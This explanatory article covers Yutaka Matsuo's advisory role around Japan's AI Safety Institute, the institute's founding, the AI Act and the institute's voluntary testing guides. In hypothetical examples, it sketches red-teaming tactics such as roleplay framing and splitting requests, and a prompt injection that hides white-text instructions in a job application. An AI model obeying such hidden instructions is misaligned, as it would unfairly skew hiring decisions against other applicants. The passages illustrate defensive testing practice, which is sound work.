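# Yutaka Matsuo on Japan's AI Safety Institute

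## Who is Yutaka Matsuo, and what is the Japan AI Safety Institute?

Yutaka Matsuo (松尾豊, born 1975) is a Japanese computer scientist and a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo. Since May 2023 he has chaired the Japanese government's main expert bodies on artificial intelligence. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is the government body that studies how to evaluate the safety of AI systems. The government announced it in December 2023, at a meeting of a council that Matsuo chaired, and launched it on 14 February 2024. Matsuo knows the institute as a government adviser and has never run it. For part of the time since its launch, its director has sat on bodies he chaired.

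### Matsuo's career and offices

Matsuo received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 2002 and joined the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research body that later became a partner of the AI Safety Institute. According to SoftBank Group's *Biography* (2024), he was a visiting scholar at Stanford from 2005, returned to Tokyo as an associate professor in 2007 and became a full professor in April 2019. His laboratory teaches more people and produces more start-ups than is usual for a university group. *生成AIの動向と日本の展望*, his May 2024 slides on generative AI and Japan's prospects, reports that more than 12,000 people took the laboratory's courses in the 2023 school year and that 23 start-ups had come out of it.

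He holds two posts outside the university and the government. Since 2017 he has chaired the Japan Deep Learning Association, which promotes the use of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies current AI. Boston Global Forum's *Advanced AI Technologies for Government 24/7* (2025) still listed him as chair in April 2025. He has also been an external director of SoftBank Group, the technology investment company, since June 2019, and SoftBank Group's *Personnel Change and Formation of Board Directors, Audit & Supervisory Board Members* (2026) still listed him as a director in June 2026.

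Matsuo does his government work through three bodies. He chaired the AI Strategy Council when it began its discussions on 11 May 2023. The Cabinet Office (内閣府), which coordinates AI policy across the ministries, publishes the council's papers. Its first membership list, *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*, lists eight experts, including a lawyer, the head of a data-centre company and the head of a firm that represents manga artists.

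The AI System Study Group, also led by Matsuo, followed in August 2024 to consider whether Japan needed an AI law. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) records that the institute's executive director served as the group's deputy chair. The group's work led to the AI Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025. Five days later the minister in charge, Minoru Kiuchi, thanked "Chair Matsuo" and others for their work on it, according to 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of the council's fourteenth meeting.

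At the same meeting, the prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, promised a new expert body under the Act, the AI Strategy Expert Panel. The minutes of the panel's first meeting, 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回）議事概要* (2025), show that its sixteen members elected Matsuo chair on 19 September 2025. The institute's director is also a member. Matsuo was still active on the panel in November 2026, when the news site 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) reported that he was one of six people in a working group choosing the indicators by which the government will measure its AI plan.

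### The institute at its launch

The government placed the institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), an existing public agency that works on digital skills and cybersecurity, rather than creating a new agency by statute. IPA staff became its secretariat. The launch plan, 内閣府's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), lists ten ministries and agencies as participants, including the economy, foreign and defence ministries, the National Police Agency and the National Security Secretariat. Four research institutes also take part: AIST, RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology.

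Because so many ministries were involved, the institute was organized in three levels. At the top, a council of the ministries was to meet two or three times a year to set the government's policy on AI safety, with the Cabinet Office as its secretariat. Below it, a steering committee chaired by the institute's director was to meet monthly. Five teams inside IPA handled the daily work, covering planning, technology, evaluation frameworks, standards and security.

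The first executive director was Akiko Murakami. She started as a researcher in natural language processing at IBM in Japan, moved into software development there, and then joined the insurer Sompo Japan, where she was chief digital officer. At the ministries' first joint meeting on 29 February 2024, she said that she would run the institute alongside her job at the insurer, and that she had found safety important as a researcher, developer and user of AI, according to the minutes, 内閣府's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024). She still held both posts in July 2026, according to an overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026).

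The launch plan gives the institute three tasks, which the Cabinet Office labelled provisional:

- It studies the criteria for safety evaluation. This includes surveys of standards, checking tools, defences against disinformation and the links between AI and cybersecurity, along with work on guidance and on a test environment.
- It studies how to carry out such evaluations in practice, in discussion with industry and universities.
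- It works with its foreign counterparts, in the first place the British and American AI safety institutes.

The word 検討, "study" or "consideration", recurs in the first two tasks. The same plan summarizes the role of the British institute, which was to evaluate advanced AI systems itself, independently of commercial pressure, and to do basic research on safety. Japan's institute started with the narrower job of working out how others could test. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, an English overview from June 2024, states that the institute "is not an R&D organization". In its first year it accordingly published material for others to use, such as a comparison of Japanese and American guidance on AI risk in April 2024 and testing guides for companies in September.

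The institute also has no regulatory powers. None of its three tasks allows it to license a model, order a company to withdraw one or impose a fine. It doesn't make policy either. By its own account, the Cabinet Office and the ministries give it policies and directives, and it investigates and advises on that basis. The launch plan also requires it to clear its position with the ministries before any dealings abroad and to report the results promptly.

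The AI Act, which carries no penalties, did not turn the institute into a regulator either. In June 2025 Ishiba said that if AI infringed people's rights, the state would investigate and, where necessary, guide or advise the businesses concerned. He did not mention the institute. The government has since enlarged it, to twelve ministries and agencies by July 2026, and in October 2026 the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, asked for it to be strengthened further, according to *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), a page from the prime minister's office (首相官邸).

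### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation tests an AI system for harmful or unreliable behaviour against stated criteria. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put a chatbot on its Japanese website. The tester first sets the criterion that the chatbot must not explain how to make a poisonous gas from household cleaners. She then writes a hundred requests for such instructions in Japanese, some blunt, some polite and some presented as school homework, and a hundred matching requests in English. She sends them all and counts the answers that break the criterion. If two English requests and fifteen Japanese ones succeed, the developer learns that the chatbot refuses less reliably in Japanese, which a test in English alone would have missed.

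Red teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave, with the tester changing her approach as she goes. She might ask the chatbot to speak as a character in a novel, or spread the request over several innocent-looking questions. This produces a list of attacks that worked, whereas the earlier test produced a failure rate. In November 2024 Singapore held an international red-teaming exercise covering many languages and cultures. The Japanese participants included the University of Tokyo and the Japan Deep Learning Association. Matsuo belongs to both, but there is no sign that he took part himself.

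The institute's official definition of safety includes fairness, the protection of personal data, security against outside attack, and enough transparency for people to verify how a system works. Preventing dangerous instructions is only a small part of it. The definition covers physical, psychological and economic harm, so a chatbot that leaks a customer's address is unsafe, as is one that explains how to make poison gas. Japanese officials and advisers often use "AI safety" in this broad sense, and a reader who expects a debate about catastrophic risk can easily misread them.

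The institute has also treated excessive fear of AI as a danger. At the second joint meeting of the ministries, on 18 June 2024, Murakami spoke of avoiding the risk that people would fear AI more than they had expected to and so stop using it. The minutes, 内閣府's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第２回） 議事要旨* (2024), list Matsuo as the only outside expert present and record no remarks by him.

### How to read the evidence on Matsuo's views

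Matsuo has been close to the institute from the beginning, but he has said little about it on record. Much of what could be mistaken for his opinion is someone else's or can't be attributed to anyone in particular. The sources fall into three grades.

The best evidence is what Matsuo wrote, or said in a record that names him as the speaker. In his slides from May 2024, he wrote that Japan had started from a difficult position but had "kept playing the best moves" over the past year, and he listed the founding of the institute among those moves, under the heading of responses to risk. He clearly approved, but the institute gets only one line in a long list, with no reason given, so the slide doesn't show what he thought it should do. Conversations are more useful here. *AIは、人間の敵か味方か？* (2024), a roundtable held in April 2024 and published in ジャパン・スポットライト, included both Matsuo and Murakami,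 and the magazine printed each speaker's name.

Remarks recorded under Matsuo's name need careful reading because, as chair, he may be summarising other members' views. Most of his statement near the end of the council's June 2025 meeting summarised what other members had just said, including warm praise for the AI Act. He marked this summary as their opinion, so it would be a mistake to quote the praise as his. He then gave his own view, which was that Japan has much to gain because it has been slow to adopt AI.

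A report by a body Matsuo chaired is weaker evidence of his own views. It shows what he was willing to put forward under his name as chair, and he could presumably have fought a passage he strongly objected to. But other members and secretariat officials also shape these reports, and members settle for wording they would not have chosen. The deputy chair of the AI System Study Group was Murakami, the head of the institute, so if a report from that group recommends a larger role for the institute, the idea may be Murakami's as easily as Matsuo's.

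Unattributed remarks are the weakest evidence of Matsuo's views on the institute. In the minutes of the AI Strategy Council, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) names the ministers, and sometimes the chair, but leaves most members' comments unattributed. Its *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of the 22 May 2024 meeting, includes several comments about the institute. One member said that its founding and the start of its work had been very significant. Another asked how government organisations, including the institute, could attract more specialists. Seven experts attended, including Matsuo, and any of them could have made either comment. The minutes note that Matsuo gave a presentation on generative AI in industry, but they don't record what he said, apart from one remark that the deputy chief cabinet secretary, Hideki Murai, repeated later in the meeting. According to Murai, Matsuo had said that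 Japan, once losing by 20 to 80, had brought the score to 30 to 70. This remark is second-hand and concerns Japan's standing in AI generally.

Counting the comments can occasionally help identify an unnamed speaker. The minutes of June 2025 contain five comments marked only "member", but only four members attended besides the chair. Matsuo's summary covers four of the five. The one he left out praises the government for taking the necessary steps since generative AI appeared and says it is now time to go on the attack, which is close to the language of his slides. Matsuo probably made this comment, but one of the four members may have spoken twice, so the attribution is too uncertain to quote it as his. The comment also does not mention the institute.

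Missing names are less of a problem from September 2025, because the Cabinet Office identified every speaker in the minutes of the Expert Panel's first meeting. Murakami and the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka both argued there for a stronger institute. Matsuo's entry is among the shortest and doesn't mention the institute. He said that Japan could compete with the world if it followed the right strategy, and that the time had come for a counter-offensive. The omission doesn't necessarily mean he was indifferent to the institute, since chairs often say little so that others can speak, and the minutes give only the main points of what each person said.

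## How did the AI Strategy Council's discussions lead to the institute?

The AI Strategy Council met seven times between May and December 2023. Its members repeatedly asked who would check that AI companies behaved responsibly, but the minutes of the first, fifth, sixth and seventh meetings contain no proposal for a safety institute. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced Japan's institute at the end of the seventh meeting, seven weeks after Britain announced its own.

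### The first meeting and the list of issues

Kishida announced the council on 9 May 2023, at a meeting with young AI executives. ChatGPT was spreading quickly, and he said much would depend on whether the government could keep up, according to Jiji Press's *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で―岸田首相* (2023). Two days later, Matsuo opened the first meeting by saying he wanted to sort out the issues around AI to set the scope for later discussions.

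At the council's first meeting, one member described a recent World Economic Forum conference on generative AI, where some participants wanted developers to show that a system was safe before releasing it, much as drug companies need approval for a medicine. The member did not endorse this view. Another member warned that a country without its own large language model can only observe such systems from outside, and that safety standards based on such observation might hold the technology back. This member wanted Japan to build a model at least as large as GPT-3 and learn from it. The minutes, AI戦略会議's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), do not name either speaker.

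On 26 May the members published a tentative list of issues, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023). They wrote that generative AI needed "guardrails", and that the government should consider third-party certification and audits when it revised its guidelines for companies. They also doubted whether anyone could confirm in practice that developers were following the rules on personal data. An annex on foreign policy noted that the United States planned public evaluations of AI systems.

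The council's members were aware of the problem of verification from the start, but they did not propose a new body to deal with it. In the passage on how the government should organize itself, they relied on the council and the AI Strategy Team, a group of ministry officials led by Hideki Murai, then an aide to the prime minister.

### Hiroshima and Bletchley Park

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the Hiroshima summit in May. By 30 October it had produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code was voluntary, and the guidelines Japan was preparing for its own companies had no legal force either, so the council had to consider how to get developers and companies to comply.

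At the fifth meeting, on 8 September, one member asked who would monitor compliance, and noted that the drafters of a Council of Europe treaty on AI were discussing whether countries would need an independent supervisory body. Another expected the debate to move on to what the state would do when a company failed in its duties. Both remarks are unattributed in the minutes, AI戦略会議's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). They are the closest the council came that autumn to discussing a new institution, but the institute Japan founded is quite different from such a supervisor because it has no power over companies.

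Japan modelled its institute on Britain's. The British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and on the second day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak presented plans for an AI Safety Institute. The institute would be a permanent version of a taskforce that the UK government called the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. The United States, which had issued a presidential order on AI a few days earlier, placed its own institute inside NIST, the national standards agency.

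Kishida joined the summit online. Takuo Komori, a parliamentary vice-minister, went in person and told the other delegates about VoiceTra, a translation app developed by a Japanese state research institute. He also discussed the Hiroshima AI Process with ministers from Britain, Italy and Australia and with an American ambassador. The official account of his trip, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo’s Participation* (2023), contains nothing about a Japanese safety institute.

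### The sixth meeting

The council met again on 7 November, five days after the summit ended. The Cabinet Office presented ideas for getting companies to follow the guidelines, including third-party certification and external audits. Jiji Press's *生成AI学習、国のデータ提供 来春にも開発企業へ* (2023) reported the next morning that the government would consider a certification scheme for AI developers.

One member welcomed the attempt to make companies' internal controls visible, saying that if done well it would protect the people affected by AI and help the companies compete. But the member pointed out that companies with the Privacy Mark, a Japanese certificate for handling personal data, had still had incidents, and that it was unclear how far an audit could deal with bias or unfairness. An audit also covers a system at one moment, while some AI systems keep learning afterwards. The member added that a long,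 rigid checklist might only create more paperwork, and concluded that certification must not mislead people into thinking an AI model as a whole had been approved.

The institute later avoided giving any such seal, but no document connects that choice with the warning.

A second member pointed out that the British summit and the Hiroshima AI Process dealt with advanced, high-risk AI, while the Japanese discussion covered AI more broadly. This difference was still present in March 2024, when 内閣府 (2024) compared the three countries' institutes in slides. The slides listed the Japanese institute's scope as not limited to generative AI or large general-purpose models, though they marked this entry as provisional.

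The last speaker in this part of the meeting said that other countries were moving fast, citing the British summit and the American order. Japan had its tentative list of issues from May, the speaker said, but it was important to put out something that went a step further. This reads as a request for a stronger statement, not for an organisation.

The minutes, AI戦略会議's *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), do not name the speakers of these remarks. The last remark may be Matsuo's. Seven experts attended, including him, and this part of the minutes contains seven comments. Some of the others point to a particular colleague. For example, the speaker whom Chinese AI manga companies had approached for help was almost certainly the head of the firm that represents manga artists. If each expert spoke once, one of the seven comments is Matsuo's, and a brief closing remark about the council's own work would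 suit a chair. But, as with the minutes of June 2025, the count is too uncertain to quote the remark as his.

Whoever made the remark, Murai took up the phrase in his closing comments. By then deputy chief cabinet secretary, he said he wanted to go a step further, given the American order and developments in the technology. He hoped to hear the members' views on new issues before the end of the year.

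### The ruling party's proposal

The Liberal Democratic Party, which Kishida led, asked for an institute a week before he announced it. On 14 December its digital policy division published an emergency proposal, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023). The party praised the government's speed but argued that the world was already looking beyond rule-making. As evidence it cited the British summit, the British and American institutes, the American presidential order and guidelines on secure AI development from agencies in 18 countries.

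The proposal has four parts. The party wanted the government to:

- finish the guidelines for companies, and work towards a law to secure compliance with them
- create an AI safety research institute as soon as possible
- find the necessary money and develop safety technology, for instance against disinformation
- give the government's AI teams full-time staff, because their members were doing the work alongside other jobs

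The second request was for the institute to work across the ministries and bring in experts on national security, cybersecurity and AI. It should also work closely with its British and American counterparts, draw up standards, research safety and train people in AI governance. The plan the government adopted two months later included most of these proposals, but not the training.

The government was already planning something similar. On 15 December Nikkei Asia reported that the government intended to set up a body to investigate AI security, including the military misuse of civilian AI, and would probably announce the plan at the council later that month. The report survives in Best of AI's summary, *ChatGPT, other AI to be studied for military risk by new Japan body* (2023). A day later the newspaper Yomiuri ran a headline about a new AI safety organisation that would work with Britain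 and the United States. tt-ai's *AI Safety Institute* includes the headline in a collection of links. The council's members could have read about the institute in the press before they met.

### The seventh meeting

The meeting on 21 December lasted twenty-five minutes. Two ministers reported on the Hiroshima AI Process and the draft guidelines for companies, Matsuo presented the council's tasks for 2024, the members commented, and Kishida closed the meeting. A new institution was not on the agenda, and there was hardly time to debate one.

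Matsuo's *AI 戦略会議の今後の課題（案）* (2023), a two-page draft he signed as chair, covers governance, Japan's competitiveness and the wider use of AI. Two of its points concern the safety of advanced systems. Matsuo asked whether the world needed an international framework for governing these systems and exchanging information about them, and whether there should be a mechanism for disclosing safety information, consistent with what Europe and the United States were doing. An institute could help with both, but the paper does not mention one or any other body for testing AI. He also suggested studying how to secure compliance with the guidelines, possibly through new legislation.

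The press reports suggest that officials had reserved the announcement for the prime minister, which would have given them a reason to keep the plan out of the chair's paper. The omission therefore doesn't mean that Matsuo was unaware of the plan or opposed it.

The minutes, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), record no member proposing an institute either. One member, who had attended the British summit, expected some people to violate the new rules and wanted Japan to build powerful AI to counter them. Another said that "various new research institutions" would help work out, case by case, what principles such as transparency require of a company. That member may have been alluding to the coming institute, but the only institution they named was a planned Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body.

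Kishida then said that international awareness of AI safety was growing and that Britain and the United States had created institutions to research it. He said Japan also needed an organisation to work with them, research how to evaluate safety and draw up standards. The government would therefore establish an AI Safety Institute, aiming for January.

Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* said the institute might also accredit AI companies. Kishida had not said so, and the launch plan did not include accreditation, although certification was the closest the council had come to discussing a testing body.

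### From January to 29 February

The government launched the institute on 14 February, two weeks after its January target, and gave no reason for the delay. The schedule may have been too short, since Kishida had allowed about six weeks, including the New Year holidays, to find a director and settle the arrangements among the ministries.

The ministries held their first joint meeting on 29 February. Sanae Takaichi, the minister for science and technology policy, told them that the institute's work was wide-ranging and could not produce good results without their help. She asked in particular for people. Akiko Murakami, the new director, traced the movement for AI safety back to the Hiroshima AI Process. She wanted Japan to learn from countries that were ahead and then take the lead itself, and hoped the institute would help Japanese AI companies compete abroad. According to the attendance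 list in the Cabinet Office's minutes, neither Matsuo nor any other member of the council was there.

The institute's first timetable, in the Cabinet Office's launch plan, relied heavily on foreign work. The institute was to publish a Japanese translation of the American framework for managing AI risk by the end of March, and exchange views with the heads of the British and American institutes that same month. A comparison of the framework with Japan's own guidelines was due in May, criteria for safety evaluation in July, and a draft procedure for red teaming in August.

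### Whose idea was it?

The best-supported explanation for the institute's founding is that Japan followed a foreign example. Both Kishida and the party gave this as a reason. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) still gave the same explanation two years later, writing in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a paper from early 2026, that the British summit had led Britain and the United States to set up institutes and that Japan had followed on Kishida's instruction. The name was also borrowed. The party had used an ordinary Japanese term, AI安全研究所, while Kishida spelled out the English words "AI Safety Institute" in Japanese script.

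The party's role is harder to separate from the officials'. Its proposal is the earliest known written request for a Japanese institute, but only a day later Nikkei Asia reported the government's purpose, the kind of staff it wanted and the likely occasion for the announcement. Officials don't usually work all that out overnight, so they had probably begun after the British summit, and the party had either pressed them privately before publishing its proposal or backed a plan it already knew about. The party opened its proposal by crediting its own AI white paper of April 2023 with speeding up the government's policy, including the creation of the council.

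The council's contribution was more general. The March 2024 slides from the Cabinet Office (内閣府) listed the institute among the measures that had followed the council's list of issues, alongside copyright, guidance for schools and the government's own use of AI. The members had argued for months that voluntary rules needed some form of checking, and Murai said that he wanted to go further in light of their opinions. They helped create the demand for such checking, and Kishida announced the institute at their meeting.

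The minutes of the sixth and seventh meetings record no proposal under Matsuo's name. He could have made one in private, since he and his colleagues had drawn up the list of issues in intensive discussions with Murai's team, and those talks have no published minutes. But there is no positive evidence that he did, and calling him the institute's founder or architect would go beyond what is known.

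## What has Matsuo said about safety evaluation and standards?

Matsuo made his main remarks on AI safety under his own name at a roundtable on 4 April 2024 for the magazine *Japan SPOTLIGHT*. The other speakers were Murakami, who had been director of the institute for seven weeks, and Chizuru Suga, who headed the digital economy division at the economy ministry (METI). Matsuo asked for research on training data and on guardrails, and for legal precedents that companies could rely on. He didn't discuss who should test AI systems or what standard they should meet. The institute and the study group he chaired answered those questions for Japan.

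### The April 2024 roundtable

The moderator, Masakazu Toyoda, first asked about the technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Matsuo preferred not to start there because it would sidetrack the discussion. He expected several more major breakthroughs, but he wanted Japan to concentrate on raising productivity with the AI it already had.

When discussing risk, Matsuo named two technical problems. He said that "we need to make it clearer what kind of data we are learning from", according to the English text from JEF, the foundation that publishes the magazine. He also wanted research on how to control a model and add a guardrail system so that it does not produce output that leads to danger or discrimination.

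Matsuo used "guardrail" to mean a technical system that stops a model from giving certain answers, while Murakami used it to mean guidelines that show companies where the danger begins, so that they can use AI with confidence up to that point. She thought such guidelines were better than a law because technology changes between when a law is passed and when it is enforced. The institute has mostly produced guardrails in Murakami's sense.

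Matsuo's longest remarks on risk concerned legal risk to companies. He said that innovation often fails in Japan because the people in charge of each area avoid responsibility, and gave two examples. In the first, a company trains a model on cloud servers in Singapore, and a lawyer says that Singapore's copyright law might apply. Matsuo thought there was almost no real risk of this, but the warning makes things harder for the person in charge. In the second, someone asks whether a language model trained on personal information is itself personal information. Some may remain in the data however carefully the developer removes it, so the legal experts can only say that it is possible, and Matsuo concluded, "Then in the end, nothing can be done."

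Matsuo's remedy was for the government to set precedents with its own AI projects, with comments from legal experts. Companies could then point to those precedents, and no individual employee would have to carry the risk. The English text mentions a precedent set by "a project being conducted in the country", but the Japanese phrase, 国でやっているプロジェクト, means a project run by the state.

A safety evaluation would not settle either of his examples. It can show whether a model reveals someone's address, but not whether the model legally counts as personal information. METI has since published a checklist for contracts on the use and development of AI, which is closer to what he wanted. The ministry told the AI Strategy Council in June 2025 that companies increasingly needed to check how an AI service would handle their data. An employee can rely on a checklist, though it has less authority than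 a precedent.

### Did Matsuo support the institute?

Matsuo didn't mention the institute at the roundtable, but Suga did in her closing remarks. She hoped it would become a centre where companies and officials could work together on safety, and said she understood that Matsuo would support it (サポートしていただけるということです). Matsuo had already made his closing remark, that Japan's AI policy was in very good shape and should continue, and the discussion ended before he could respond to hers.

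There is little evidence of what this support involved, beyond Matsuo's presence at the ministries' meeting in June 2024. Murakami, the institute's head, sat on two of the bodies Matsuo chaired, and the Cabinet Office's minutes show her still attending the expert panel in April 2026. She therefore had regular access to the bodies that advise on AI policy. But no public record shows that Matsuo arranged her appointments or held a post in the institute.

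His other statements add little. In 2023 he provided slides for the council's second meeting, marked with the name of the Matsuo Institute, a company linked to his laboratory. In them he asked which problems existing law could and could not deal with, and he wanted a system for responding quickly to unknown risks. The Japanese word for "system", 体制, can mean anything from a new organisation to a better arrangement among existing ones, so the slide is too vague to read as an early proposal for the AI Safety Institute.

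Matsuo's slides for a government committee in April 2025 covered three topics: technical trends in AI, his laboratory's work with start-ups, and how to promote AI use and start-ups in Japan. Safety evaluation was not one of them. He is not known to have discussed the institute at length in any interview or lecture.

He also testified to the House of Representatives as an expert witness in 2025, the year parliament passed the AI bill. He mentioned this testimony at the council's June meeting, when he spoke about how much Japan could still gain from AI. According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府), his examples were better medical care, less work for medical staff, more efficient public administration and more advanced robots.

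On 24 April 2025, the House's cabinet committee attached a resolution to the bill asking the government to promote research on AI alignment, described as making AI act in accordance with human ethics, values and purposes. This goes further than the guardrails Matsuo had asked for, since a guardrail can block a harmful answer without changing the model's underlying objective. The committee also told the government to give full weight to the benefits of introducing AI, not only to minimise its risks. Nothing in the resolution indicates that Matsuo influenced it.

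### From the study group to the AI Act

The council took up the question of whether Japan needed an AI law on 22 May 2024, when officials presented a paper on possible rules. The AI System Study Group began work on 2 August. Its fourteen listed members included lawyers, a consumer adviser, people from Fujitsu, NEC and the telephone company NTT, and the executive director of the Japan Deep Learning Association, which Matsuo chairs. The group heard from companies that the rules would affect. 内閣府's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), for example, lists a policy official from Google's Asia-Pacific office among the witnesses on 12 September.

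The final stages moved quickly. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer in the group, gives the dates in his law firm's newsletter. The group published a draft of its interim report on 26 December, took public comments until 23 January and released the final version on 4 February 2025. The government sent a bill to parliament on 28 February. The joint meeting of the council and the study group on 4 February lasted half an hour, according to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), so the members had presumably settled the substance beforehand.

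The interim report recommended that the state respect companies' own efforts and regulate by law only where it could not expect those efforts to be enough. It still called for a new law, mainly to give the government a legal basis for asking companies, including foreign ones, how they develop and use AI. The report treated safety evaluation and certification as practices for the state to encourage, with the institute contributing technical knowledge. It did not propose requiring developers to pass an evaluation before releasing a model.

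Habuka (2025), in *Japan Shifting AI Strategy*, took the report as a sign that Japan favoured light regulation. He noted that a year earlier, the leading developed economies had seemed about to introduce major new AI rules. The approach resembles the preference for guidelines that Murakami had expressed at the roundtable, so it can't be attributed to Matsuo alone.

The AI Act is short, with 28 articles in the version sent to parliament, and came fully into force on 1 September 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's November 2025 summary, the state prepares guidelines in line with international norms, collects information, and analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests. It can then give the businesses concerned guidance and advice. Businesses "must cooperate" with the state's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing.

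The Act doesn't name the institute. It gives powers of inquiry to the state in general, and the institute's role depends on what ministers ask of it. METI described that role in a written statement to the council in June 2025, promising to help the institute become a domestic and international hub for AI safety evaluation methods. Matsuo did not mention the institute in the remarks attributed to him by name at the same meeting.

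A developer in Japan therefore decides for itself whether to test a model, whether to follow the institute's guides, whether to hire an outside evaluator and whether to publish the results. Other laws still apply, so a company that leaks customers' data can break the law on personal information whether or not it has tested its chatbot.

### What the institute's guides ask a developer to do

The institute published two testing guides in September 2024, one on what to evaluate and one on red teaming. It presented both that November in *AIの戦略を支えるAIセーフティ* (2024), its slides for a symposium on AI quality management.

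The evaluation guide gives developers and providers ten perspectives from which to examine a system:

- harmful output
- false information and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk or unintended uses
- privacy
- security
- explainability, or whether people can see the grounds for an answer
- robustness, or whether the system stays reliable when its input varies
- data quality
- verifiability, or whether the records allow someone to check the system later

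For each perspective, the guide describes the risks and suggests questions to ask. The red-teaming guide has fifteen steps in three stages. A company first forms a team and prepares a test environment. The team then works out what could go wrong, plans attacks that would cause it, and carries them out. Finally, the team reports the results, and the company fixes the weaknesses and checks that the fixes work.

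Suppose a staffing agency adapts a language model to read job applications and recommend whom to interview. To evaluate it from the fairness perspective, testers take 200 applications and make two copies of each, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. In 160 pairs the tool treats both copies alike. In 31 pairs it recommends only the man, and in 9 only the woman. If the tool favored neither sex, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand such tests.

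The testers then check data quality and find that the agency adapted the model on ten years of its own hiring decisions, during which its recruiters had mostly interviewed men. The fairness test showed only that there was a problem, but now the agency can try to correct the data.

The red team first tests a different risk, that an applicant might manipulate the recommendation. One member hides a sentence in white text on a white page, telling the model to rank this candidate first. A recruiter wouldn't see it, but the model reads it. The team tries twenty versions, and six work. The agency then adds a filter that removes hidden text, and the team repeats the attack.

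The guides do not set a pass mark, so the agency has to decide whether a split of 31 to 9 is acceptable and whether six successful attacks out of twenty should delay the launch. It can also keep the results private.

### How the guides compare with the research Matsuo asked for

The guides cover both of Matsuo's technical concerns. Data quality is one of the ten perspectives, and several others, especially harmful output and fairness, test whether a model's guardrails work. Matsuo had asked for research and development, however. A guide can help a company discover that a guardrail fails, but the company must still build a better one.

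The institute leaves most of this research to its partners. AISI Japan's *AIパートナーシップにおけるAIの安全性に係る取組の紹介* (2025) lists twenty projects at five public bodies. The National Institute of Informatics had the most, with six, including test questions for the safety of language models, automatic safety evaluation of open systems in Japanese, and automated red teaming over several conversation turns. RIKEN was studying how attacks on AI systems work. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology was preparing language data for training and researching ways to check a model's answers against information on the web.

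Yutaka Oiwa, a researcher at AIST, led a project that combined research with writing safety standards. It ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and covered the evaluation of training data, models and finished systems, according to AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business "Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement"*. AISI Japan has also set up a working group with industry on putting safety evaluation into practice. A chart from AISI Japan shows subgroups for healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a stated standard).

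This fairly closely matches what Matsuo asked for in April 2024, but the similarity doesn't show that he caused it. Researchers in many countries were working on the same problems, and neither of his requests was unusual.

Training data is the harder of the two problems. The National Institute of Informatics leads a project to build fully open Japanese language models, whose training data outsiders can examine. But most of the generative AI people use in Japan comes from abroad, as the House committee noted in its resolution. If a foreign developer keeps its training data secret, the staffing agency in the example can examine only the hiring records it added itself. The agency can ask the developer the questions in the guide, but the developer can decline to answer.

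### Are voluntary rules strong enough?

The obvious objection to this system is that it mainly places demands on careful developers, who would probably test their models anyway, while careless ones can ignore the guides without penalty. The objection is harder to dismiss because the government cited public support for regulation in arguing for its AI bill, yet proposed a bill without penalties. Its summary of the bill cites a KPMG survey in which 77% of people in Japan said that AI needs regulation, compared with 67% in the United States and 56% in China. Only 13% in Japan thought that existing rules made AI safe to use.

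A member of the AI Strategy Council answered the objection on 2 June 2025. The minutes don't name the speaker, but the argument is one a lawyer would make, and only one of the four ordinary members present was a lawyer. The member accepted that opinions differed about the Act's weak enforcement, but wanted the government to treat it as a strength. The member said that when a new technology raises questions without a clear answer, officials who can impose penalties have sometimes become more cautious about using their powers. Without penalties, officials and companies can both be less defensive, and officials can raise a problem and start investigating sooner.

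The member had in mind problems that no single ministry feels responsible for because they cut across several fields of law, problems that fall into a grey area under existing law, and problems in areas where the state has usually left people to settle disputes in civil court. The member also suggested learning from foreign enforcement and lawsuits against companies such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, as models and as warnings.

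Matsuo repeated this argument when he summed up the members' views, without saying whether he agreed.

The reply is reasonable for unclear cases. If a chatbot gives a user bad advice and nobody knows which law applies, an early inquiry may do more good than a prosecution that officials are afraid to bring. But it assumes that the company will cooperate, and a company with something to hide has the least reason to do so. It also has little bearing on clear cases. If a developer's own tests show that a model gives usable instructions for making a weapon, and the developer releases it anyway, starting an inquiry sooner doesn't help much, because nobody can stop the developer under the Act.

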